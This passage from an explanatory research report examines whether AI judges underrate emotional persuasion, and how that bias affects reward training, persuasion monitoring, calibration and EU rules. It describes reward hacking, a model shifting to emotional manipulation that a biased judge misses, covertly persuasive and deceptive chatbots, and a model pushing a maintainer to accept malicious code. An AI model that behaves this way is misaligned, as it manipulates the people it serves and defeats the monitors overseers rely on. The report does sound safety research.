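In step 4, training raises the average reward but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number, β, multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. Without it, the model might drift into strange text that happens to score well. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, derive the best solution when there are two such penalties. With only one, it is

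π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀(*y*) is the starting model's probability of giving answer *y*, π(*y*) is the probability after training, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula follows from a balance. At the optimum, *r*(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) has to be the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, shifting a little probability towards the first would improve the total.

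Suppose β is 0.2 and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. Training on people's labels multiplies the odds of the warm answer by exp(0.405/0.2), or about 7.6, so the model gives it 88% of the time. Training on the AI judge's labels divides the odds by 7.6, so the model gives it 12% of the time. A difference of 20 percentage points in the labels becomes a difference of 77 points in how often the model gives the warm answer.

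| β | Warm answers after training on people's labels | Warm answers after training on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

When β is 1, the trained model gives each answer as often as the labels favor it. A smaller β weakens the penalty and exaggerates the majority preference, whoever supplied the labels. At 0.2, the model trained on people's labels gives the warm answer 88% of the time, although people preferred the plain one in 40% of comparisons. Training on the AI labels makes the model favor the plain answer instead, but the weak penalty causes much of the gap between its answers and people's preferences.

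The result also depends on the starting model. If it already gave warm answers 80% of the time, training on the AI labels would lower that to about 35%, while training on people's labels would raise it to 97%.

A judge that must choose between two answers could do more damage than the example suggests. If it always leaned slightly towards the plain answer, the labels would favour that answer in every comparison, and the reward gap would keep growing until something else in training stopped it. Scoring each answer separately reduces this risk. He and colleagues also found that models' scores matched human preferences better than their choices did, for every model and task that allowed the comparison.

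These figures assume that the two answers differ only in warmth, that the reward model learns exactly that difference, and that training reaches the optimum. In practice, training usually stops before that point, and the reward model may learn to reward something correlated with warmth, such as length.

Some evidence suggests that reward models strengthen preferences in their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that in data used to train several reward models, annotators had chosen the answer with lists 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had them. On test pairs that differed mainly in formatting, the models preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time. The formula predicts this, since even a small positive gap puts one answer ahead when the two are otherwise equal. But the models disagreed with most human raters on only about 15% of these pairs, so much of the apparent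 strengthening may have matched people's taste.

### When training penalises influence

The same discount can have the opposite effect if developers use an AI judge to keep a model from swaying people too much. Suppose a company trains a shopping assistant to make sales but subtracts a penalty based on the judge's estimate of each reply's influence:

score = v × S − λ × Ŝ

*S* is the share of customers the reply sways, and *Ŝ* is the judge's estimate of that share. The weights *v* and λ set how much the sales and the penalty count.

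The assistant could sway 40% of customers by giving reasons, or the same 40% by playing on their worries. The judge correctly estimates 40% for the reasoned reply but only 25% for the emotional one. Both replies earn the same reward for sales, but the penalty is 0.40λ for the reasoned reply and 0.25λ for the emotional one. The emotional reply's total reward is therefore 0.15λ higher, because the judge underestimated its influence.

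With λ at 2 and β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the emotional reply by exp(0.30/0.2), or about 4.5. If the assistant used each approach half the time before training, it would use the emotional one 82% of the time afterward, whereas training on an accurate judge's verdicts would have left that share at 50%.

A fixed limit would create the same incentive. Suppose the company rejects any reply estimated to sway more than 25% of customers, and the judge always underestimates emotional influence by the same proportion. Reasoned replies could then sway at most 25% of customers, while emotional ones could sway up to 40%.

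More generally, if the judge detects a fraction *c_r* of the influence of reasoned replies and *c_e* of the influence of emotional ones, the emotional reply's advantage is

λ × S × (c_r − c_e)

A judge that underestimates both kinds of influence by the same fraction makes the penalty too lenient for both to the same degree, so neither gains an advantage.

The argument assumes that something in training rewards influence, as sales do here, because otherwise the best reply would sway nobody. The argument also assumes that the emotional approach works about as well on customers as the reasoned one. If it swayed far fewer of them, the lost sales could outweigh the smaller penalty.

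Another part of the reward could also cancel the emotional reply's advantage. If the reward included the AI labels from the stroke example, which put the warm answer 0.405 behind, λ would have to exceed 2.7 for the emotional reply to score higher. Judges' tendency to mark down emotional tone in tests of sentiment bias could also reduce the advantage, as could a filter that penalises appeals to fear whatever their predicted effect.

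Finally, the judge has to underestimate how much emotion influences other people, not just find an emotional reply less appealing. The best evidence that models do this comes from the small set of purely emotional replies on ChangeMyView. Nobody appears to have tested whether this kind of penalty makes a model more emotional.

### Agreement between AI and human labels

AI judges agree with people's preferences often enough to be useful for training, but we can infer little about emotion from the overall agreement rate. A study by He and colleagues compared ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, with existing human labels. When the models chose the more helpful of two answers, they matched people 66% to 74% of the time. On harmlessness, GPT-4 matched people only 56% of the time when it chose between answers, but 79% when it scored them separately.

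Newer models have done no better on harder questions of taste. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026), GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judged 27,734 pairs of answers that people had already compared. The researchers left out prompts with a single correct answer. The models agreed with people's choices 68% to 70.5% of the time and with one another about 82% of the time.

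An AI judge that agrees with people 70% of the time could discount emotion severely or not at all. If emotion decided people's preference in one pair out of 20, a judge that got every such pair wrong would lose only 5 percentage points of agreement. To detect a discount, researchers have to measure how much weight people and models each give to emotion.

### The weight of emotion in preference labels

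Wedgwood and colleagues did something similar without choosing the features in advance. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to break the differences between paired answers into 32 recurring features. GPT-5.1 described each feature from examples. Eighteen of the descriptions held up when another model checked them against new pairs.

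One of these features separated answers about emotions, empathy or spirituality from answers about personal growth, challenge and resilience. People and models both favoured the emotional answers, but instead of discounting them, the models favoured them more strongly than people did, by at least 7 percentage points after the researchers controlled for length.

This is still weak evidence about emotional appeals, because the feature combined empathy with spirituality, and the alternative to emotion was encouragement to grow, which is not really an appeal to reason. Another feature showed that models favored answers about concrete structures and measurable processes, whereas people tended to favor flexibility and accepting uncertainty. An AI judge may therefore favor both empathy and concreteness more than people do.

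Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, also compared people with a model, using 10,000 conversations. Two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo had each chosen the better answer in every conversation. For 40 traits, the researchers had another model note which answer showed more of the trait, then calculated

strength = κ × relevance

where κ is Cohen's kappa between the preference and the trait, and relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer showed more of the trait. If one answer were more empathetic in half the pairs, and people chose it 60% of the time, κ would be 0.2 and the strength would be 0.10.

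In the human labels, empathy had a strength of 0.10, friendliness 0.12 and expressing emotion 0.04. GPT-4-Turbo differed most from people on length, formatting and formality, so the difference on each emotional trait can't have been more than about 0.06. Findeis and colleagues conclude that the model generally rewarded the same traits as people did, only more strongly. But a difference of 0.06 would be large relative to an effect of 0.10, so the result is stronger evidence against the model penalizing empathy than against it rewarding empathy less than people did.

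*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that most supports a discount. GPT-4o answered questions about values, such as whether family is important, and then rewrote the answers in different styles, including warm and cold ones. Four prompted AI judges and two trained reward models chose between the versions. With no information about the user, the six models tended to prefer cold, formal answers, although the preference was statistically clear for only some of them. Ghate and colleagues don't report how often people would choose the warm versions, so we can't tell whether the models chose them less often than people would.

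The judges could follow a stated preference for warmth, at least when they were given little else. When the best models saw only the relevant preferences, they picked the answer that fitted the user more than 99% of the time, though the researchers had kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 always did so. Accuracy fell below 75% when the models were also given about 200 statements of the user's values. Accuracy was about 3 points lower for warmth than for the other styles. A developer who wants warm answers would therefore do better to say so briefly in the judge's instructions than to rely on the judge to infer it from a long profile.

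### What people actually prefer

Human labels don't always show the preference for warm answers assumed in the stroke example. In data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, Findeis and colleagues found that empathy, friendliness and emotion each had a strength of only 0.02. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the answers people chose contained slightly more joy and love, and slightly less anger, than the ones they rejected. Yet *HumT DumT* (2025) found that preferred answers were about 4% less human-like in tone, except in greetings, where people preferred a more human-like tone.

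These findings are compatible because an answer can be cheerful without sounding human. They mean that a judge that picks a plain answer over a chatty one could be choosing what human readers prefer. The prompt also matters, since a worried relative probably wants more sympathy than someone comparing tax rates.

AI judges can also reward flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues took answers to 100 questions in which the user expressed an opinion, and wrote versions of those answers with added flattery and excessive agreement. AI judges preferred the flattering versions about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred them about half the time. Trained reward models were closer to people in their preferences. An AI judge may therefore undervalue a moving argument and overvalue a compliment to the user, and both biases would enter the same training labels.

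Human labels would not necessarily prevent this. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed human preferences and found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people would choose.

Studies may disagree partly because of how well their judges recognise empathy. *Echo-N1* (2025) found general-purpose models unreliable at judging it, even with careful prompts. A reward model trained on human labels did better than commercial models on comparisons labelled by the same annotators, though this may be partly because it learned their tastes. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), people were more likely to pick the conversation a model had rated more empathetic when its ratings were further apart, with each extra point of difference raising the odds by about 15%. Models may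 therefore notice obvious differences in empathy but miss the subtle ones that decide many comparisons.

Most of these studies concern warmth towards the user, and none isolates attempts to persuade someone by arousing pity or fear. A judge could favour a reply that comforts a grieving user and still mark down a charity's appeal about a grieving child. Chen and Eger's arguments, rewritten to be more or less emotional, could help test this. Researchers could fit one reward model to people's choices between these arguments and another to an AI judge's choices. They could then train a copy of the same model with each reward model and see whether any difference in the labels grows as the formula predicts.

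### Training models to be warmer

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the last step of the process, from reward to behaviour, on a large scale with human reactions. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would get a "love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages got one, so the researchers increased the share to 10% in their set of a million examples to give the model enough to learn from.

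The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot with rewards for helpfulness, safety and the predicted reaction. The versions differed only in how much the predicted reaction counted. Users tried all three.

| Weight on "love" | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +10% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

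The chatbot became more cheerful as the reward's weight increased, while its replies stayed about the same length. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. These results support the general claim that rewarding tone changes it, and that a larger reward changes it more. Because the labels came from users, the experiment doesn't show how an AI judge would have rated the same replies.

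The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developers wanted. Users often gave hearts to messages that closed a conversation, so the chatbot learned to close conversations. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user who was still typing. A reward that favoured unemotional answers could be just as easy to satisfy superficially. For instance, a model might drop its expressions of sympathy without arguing any better.

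A colder model might be more accurate, however. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, had about 3,700 chatbot replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, then trained five models on them. The warm models gave wrong answers more often on tests of general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The increase averaged 7.4 percentage points, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief.

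Warmth itself seems to be the cause. When the researchers trained two of the models on cold versions of the same replies, the models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

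Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models to imitate examples, without a reward model, so rewarding warmth might not cause the same loss of accuracy. A reward model that also penalised errors might prevent some of that loss. But the result complicates the choice between the two trained models in the stroke example. The one that gives warm answers 88% of the time is closer to what most people prefer, but it may also be more likely to give a frightened relative bad medical information.

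### Correcting the reward

Developers can reduce a known bias by adding training pairs that contradict it. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate features such as vagueness, jargon and flattery, labelled the exaggerated versions as worse, and trained a reward model further on these pairs. The model's disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often the model and people preferred the exaggerated versions fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points. The model's score on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

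This remedy would need to be changed for emotional appeals. It is fairly safe to label a vaguer answer as worse, but a more emotional one may be better, and always labelling it as worse would teach the reward model to discount emotion even if it hadn't done so before. The labels for the extra pairs would need to come from the people the language model will write for, and to favour each version as often as those people do.

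## How can persuasion risk to real audiences be monitored?

A company can estimate how many people a model might sway by using an AI judge, simulating the audience with models, or running a trial with people. AI judges are cheap enough to check every message, but their forecasts of belief change are only moderately accurate, and would be too low for emotional messages if the judges discount emotional appeals. Trials with people avoid that error but cover far fewer messages. They may therefore be most useful for correcting an AI judge's forecasts, with a separate correction for each kind of appeal.

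| Instrument | What it measures | Rough cost | Effect of an emotional discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | A forecast of persuasion, or the techniques in a text | Often under a cent per judgment | Forecasts are too low for emotional messages |
| Simulated audience | The answers of models playing readers | The same, multiplied by the number of simulated readers | Every simulated reader may share the error |
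| Trial with people | Changes in what people believe or do | About $4 per person for 20 minutes | None, unless an AI judge chooses which messages to test |

The $4 figure comes from the experiment by Shen and colleagues, who paid participants $12 an hour. At $4 each, paying all 1,035 participants comes to about $4,000 before fees and staff time.

### Forecasting belief change

Shen and colleagues use their dataset, PUPPET, to test whether AI judges can estimate how much a conversation changes someone's mind. Participants in the United States and the United Kingdom chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. In four of the six versions, the chatbot had a hidden aim and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The aim was either harmful, such as getting people to spend more, or meant to benefit them. Some versions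 also adapted the conversation to the participant's profile.

Participants rated how strongly they believed a related statement, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. In the investing example, the statement was that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial. Ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points, up or down. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the chatbot had a harmful aim.

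The researchers first applied four existing detection methods, with GPT-4o as the judge. These produced nine scores for qualities such as deception, truthfulness and manipulative strategies. Eight of the scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief change. The ninth, a rating of how persuasive the conversation was overall, had a correlation of 0.137. Asking the judge about persuasion directly seems to help, but a correlation that low is of little practical use.

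Four models then forecast each participant's second rating from the conversation, the statement and the first rating, both with and without a profile of the participant's demographics and personality.

| Model | Correlation without profile | Correlation with profile | Typical miss without profile (points) | Average error without profile | Average error with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.45 | 14.3 | −1.3 | −1.6 |
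| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 0.43 | 16.6 | +2.8 | +1.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.41 | 15.9 | +2.1 | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 15.6 | −0.1 | −1.2 |

The correlations are far better than those of the detection methods, but the typical errors are large. A forecast that nobody would change their mind would have been off by 15.7 points on average, the size of the average change, and only GPT-4o clearly did better. The models look slightly better on root-mean-square error, which penalises large errors more heavily. They scored between 20 and 22, while a forecast of no change would have scored at least 22.

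Each error is the forecast rating minus the real one, so a negative average means the forecasts were too low overall. Shen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o underestimates how much people's beliefs change. That is only partly right, because beliefs could move either way, and a forecast that is too low can exaggerate a fall as well as understate a rise.

The forecasts were most accurate when the chatbot was most openly manipulative, with a harmful aim and a personalised approach. GPT-4o's correlation in that condition was 0.54. When a personalised chatbot had a benign aim, the four models' correlations were only 0.18 to 0.34. A monitor may therefore be least accurate on subtle influence, which people are also least likely to notice and report.

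All four forecasters are well behind the current models, which might do better. The experiment also avoided high-stakes subjects and measured beliefs immediately after the conversation. The size of the belief changes doesn't seem specific to GPT-4o, though. When 115 other people talked to Gemini 2.5 Flash, their ratings moved by an average of 15.8 points.

Anthropic met a similar problem in *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models* (2024). People found arguments by Claude 3 about as persuasive as arguments by human writers, which Linch's *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world* (2026) calls rough parity. But when the researchers had a model score persuasiveness instead, its scores did not correlate well with people's.

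### Why a good correlation can hide a bias

A correlation measures whether forecasts rise and fall with the real results, and ignores whether they are at the right level. For any constant *a* and any positive *b*,

corr(a + b × forecast, result) = corr(forecast, result)

Suppose three messages move people by 2, 6 and 10 points, and a judge forecasts 1, 3 and 5. The forecasts have a correlation of 1 with the real effects, but each is half the true size. The judge's ranking would correctly show which message to examine first, but its forecasts would miss that the third message exceeds a limit of 6 points.

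An average error near zero can be misleading too, because opposite errors cancel out. DeepSeek's average error without profiles was almost zero, but it would have been the same if the model had forecast 4 points too much for reasoned conversations and 4 points too little for an equal number of emotional ones. Shen and colleagues compared the models' errors across the six versions of the experiment, but not across kinds of appeal, so PUPPET doesn't yet show whether the forecasters discount emotion. Someone could find out by labelling the appeals in the conversations, but the labelling would need care. Two trained annotators who labelled the tactics in 98 of the chatbot's messages agreed on only 55% of them.

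### Simulated audiences

In a simulated audience, models play readers of different ages, backgrounds or personalities and report how they would react. Some of the experiments described earlier were close to this. Chen and colleagues had models play people who had posted on ChangeMyView, and Wu had them play jurors with assigned political outlooks.

An emotional discount would distort the results from a simulated audience. Models playing the ChangeMyView authors accepted far fewer purely emotional replies than the real authors did, and adding more simulated readers would not correct this. It would only make the estimate of the model's own response more precise, as with the repeated runs of GPT-4o on the war-crimes appeal, and that precision could make a wrong figure look trustworthy.

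More detailed characters might help, but PUPPET gives little reason to expect it. Adding profiles improved DeepSeek's correlation and left the others almost unchanged. This is also evidence against the idea that AI judges undervalue emotion because they know too little about the listener, but it is weak because a personality score reveals little about the experiences that make a particular story moving.

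Few studies in this field have checked their methods against real people's reactions. Shen and colleagues compared 14 earlier datasets and studies of persuasion or manipulation, and credited only three with validating their results against people's behaviour. Some of the 14 relied entirely on conversations between models.

Simulated people are more useful for studying the model that does the persuading than the people being persuaded. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five models advise simulated users on donations. All five gave advice that favoured the organisations they preferred, without being told to act on their preferences. Because this finding is about the advice, it would hold even if the simulated donors reacted quite unlike real ones, but it can't show how many real donors would have followed the advice.

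### What trials with people now measure

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has run many of the largest trials. Its 2026 review, *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?*, covers two years of this work, with dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants.

The trials now measure people's actions as well as their opinions. In the 2026 petition experiments, a conversation with a model raised the share of people who signed from about 21% to about 40%, according to Faisal's *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (2026), a news report on the review. An earlier round by Hackenburg and colleagues also measured effort by letting participants click a button up to 100 times to raise money for the group behind the petition. Those who had talked to a persuasive model clicked an average of 2.3 more times than the comparison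 group. That effect depended heavily on a single petition about child poverty and was not statistically significant without it.

Other trials follow people for longer. Faisal reports that 36% to 42% of the change in political attitudes in a 2025 experiment remained a month later. In Gausen's talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, an AISI researcher describes a month-long trial in which 3,500 people used chatbots that varied in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. The researchers created this variation by steering the models' internal activity and assigned people to the different versions at random, so they could attribute differences in attachment to the chatbot's behaviour. People came to want more of the chatbot's company while enjoying it less, according to a summary of the talk. A judge that rated single messages would probably miss an effect that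 builds up over weeks.

A trial can still be misleading if it measures the wrong outcome. Across the 15 combinations of models and prompts in the first petition experiment, how much people said they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the change in their support for the petition, but at −0.15 with the effect on signing. If a trial had recorded only opinions, informative conversations would have appeared more persuasive. A judge that overvalues argument would also have favoured them, and its agreement with the trial would have looked like good evidence that it was accurate.

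An AI judge can also bias a trial by choosing which messages people see. If a company has 1,000 messages and tests only the 20 that its judge rates most persuasive, a judge that underrates emotional appeals will leave out most of them. The trial will accurately measure the chosen messages, but it won't show whether any of the rejected ones were more persuasive.

### Does laboratory persuasion carry over to the world?

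Most participants in these trials were paid for their attention, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. One side of the argument rests on the large effects on opinions, signatures and donations. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint on experiments with debaters and fundraisers, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) treat the donations as consequential real-world behaviour. Linch also points out that ethical and practical limits may keep researchers from seeing in the laboratory what models can do.

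Linch gives the example of two tests involving ChangeMyView. In OpenAI's internal test, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Researchers from Zurich then covertly posted GPT-4o's replies on the forum, where their accounts reached the 98th percentile for changing people's minds. But the two tests measured different things, and the covert accounts posed as people with invented lives, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Those lies may explain much of the higher figure. If so, that would be a reason to worry about emotional appeals, because inventing an ordeal is a way to seek both credibility and sympathy.

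Others point to the lack of visible effects from AI persuasion. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that US campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign that texted voters using chatbots got replies from 1.7% of them, and only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

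The election results are weak evidence because polling errors have many possible causes and an advertisement made with AI differs from a conversation with an AI. The 1.7% reply rate is more informative. In one strong laboratory result, a single conversation moved 21% of participants. If the voters who replied had been equally persuadable, the campaign would have won over about 0.36% of the people it texted, or one in 280. That is far below the laboratory figure, but it could decide a very close race.

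Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise argues that the hard part is getting someone's attention. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Generating the text costs very little, so most of that money must go on reaching people.

The best evidence comes from a field experiment that measured both covert and open persuasion in the same group. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbots covertly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these participants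 had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the question had been put to a vote, the shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points.

Part of the reason was that 40% of the people in the quiet group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. Being in that group raised the chance of having at least one properly persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. The effect on those who had one because of the experiment is therefore roughly

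effect when reached = overall effect / share reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

Limited reach halved the effect, but 0.07 is still only about a fifth of 0.36. Content seems to matter more than reach. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a quiet conversation and 212 in an open one. The third of participants with the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

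A company that tried this could also lose customers. People in the quiet group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

The experiment doesn't rule out larger effects, because the instructions were deliberately restrained and the researchers had not trained the models to persuade. It also didn't compare emotional arguments with reasoned ones. In an ordinary conversation, a brief emotional remark might keep its effect better than a brief fact, or it might give the chatbot away sooner.

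Both sides could be right about what they measured, since the laboratory results concern people who are already listening. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) rates mid-2026 models between professionals and the best human persuaders in the laboratory, but between average people and professionals in the real world. Linch still worries that future models could become better than any human at what experiments leave out, such as building relationships and movements. AISI has already recorded a small case outside a persuasion experiment, in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge tried to persuade an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code.

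A monitor needs to estimate reach as well as persuasiveness. Velez and colleagues did this partly by simulation, replaying each participant's earlier conversations with the persuasive instructions added and counting how often the chatbot would have brought up basic income. Those counts predicted who would later have more persuasive conversations, but not whose opinions would change. They also suggest that outside auditors could send a chatbot the same questions at intervals and check whether its answers have become more political.

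### Calibrating an AI judge

Calibration means comparing a judge's forecasts with real results and using the differences to correct later forecasts. For emotional appeals, it could work like this:

1. Draw a random sample of the messages to be monitored, including ones the judge considers harmless, and label the appeals in each.
2. Randomly assign people from the intended audience to read one of the messages or an unrelated text, then measure the outcome that matters, such as a changed opinion or a donation.
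3. Have the judge forecast the effect of the same messages, and calculate its average error separately for each kind of appeal.
4. Subtract that error from the judge's later forecasts for the same kind of appeal.
5. Test the corrected forecasts on new messages and new people.

Here is an invented example with equal numbers of reasoned and emotional messages. The figures are average changes on a 100-point scale.

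| | Reasoned | Emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's forecast | 8 | 3 |
| Real change in people | 7 | 6 |
| Judge's error | +1 | −3 |
| Forecast after one correction for all messages | 9 | 4 |
| Forecast after separate corrections | 7 | 6 |

The judge's average error over all the messages is −1, so a single correction adds 1 point to every score. That makes the overall average right but leaves scores for reasoned messages 2 points too high and scores for emotional ones 2 points too low, so each type needs its own correction.

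The two errors also give the emotional discount. Rearranging the formula for D gives

D = error for reasoned messages − error for emotional messages = 1 − (−3) = 4 points

The correction can change which message a moderator checks. Suppose the judge forecasts 6 points for a new reasoned message and 4 for a new emotional one. The correction lowers the first forecast to 5 and raises the second to 7, so a moderator with time to check only one message should choose the emotional one.

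The number of people needed depends on how much individuals vary. In PUPPET, the standard deviation of belief change was about 22 points. With *n* people in each group, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two groups is

1.96 × 22 × √(2/n)

A margin of 3 points requires about 410 people per group. Comparing three kinds of message with an unrelated text would take four groups, or about 1,650 people, and cost $6,600 at PUPPET's rate of pay. That would be enough to detect the 4-point discount in the example, but not a 2-point one. Each group should also read many different messages, or the result could reflect a few unusually good or bad ones.

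Subtracting the judge's average error shifts its forecasts for all emotional messages by the same amount, so it can't help distinguish a strong plea from a weak one. If the forecasts also exaggerate or understate the differences between messages, researchers can fit a line relating forecasts to results for each kind of appeal. But unless that line slopes downwards, it leaves the emotional messages in the same order, so a judge that ranks them badly needs better information or training.

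A correction may also stop working when the prompt, audience or outcome changes. Adding profiles in PUPPET reduced Llama's and Gemini's overestimates but made GPT-4o's underestimate worse, so even a new prompt is a reason to test again. A correction based on British readers could fail in Japan, where emotional appeals tend to do better relative to reasoned ones, and one based on opinions could fail for donations. People who write manipulative messages may also learn what the judge misses, so it is worth continuing to test a few randomly chosen messages after the system is in use.

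AI judges are hardest to calibrate on the most dangerous messages, because researchers can't ethically try to talk volunteers into harming themselves. Shen and colleagues left out such topics and told participants about the hidden aims afterwards. Corrections for severe manipulation will therefore have to rely on results from milder cases, and may be wrong.

### What the EU and companies require

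The EU's AI Act doesn't prescribe a way to measure persuasion. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the distortion appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A list of the cues in a text could help show that a system used such techniques, but not that anyone decided differently because of them. To show that, a regulator would need evidence of how people responded, or forecasts that had been checked against such evidence.

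The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further for the most capable models. Companies can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They can choose among several kinds of evaluation, including simulations and studies with people, so they don't have to run a human trial.

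AI companies have treated persuasion risk differently. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework, leaving it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The framework doesn't define this threshold numerically, for example as a maximum change in opinion.

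None of these texts calls for reporting a judge's errors separately for each kind of appeal. A company could present an AI judge that is accurate on average but underestimates how persuasive emotional messages are, and neither the company nor a regulator would necessarily discover the problem.
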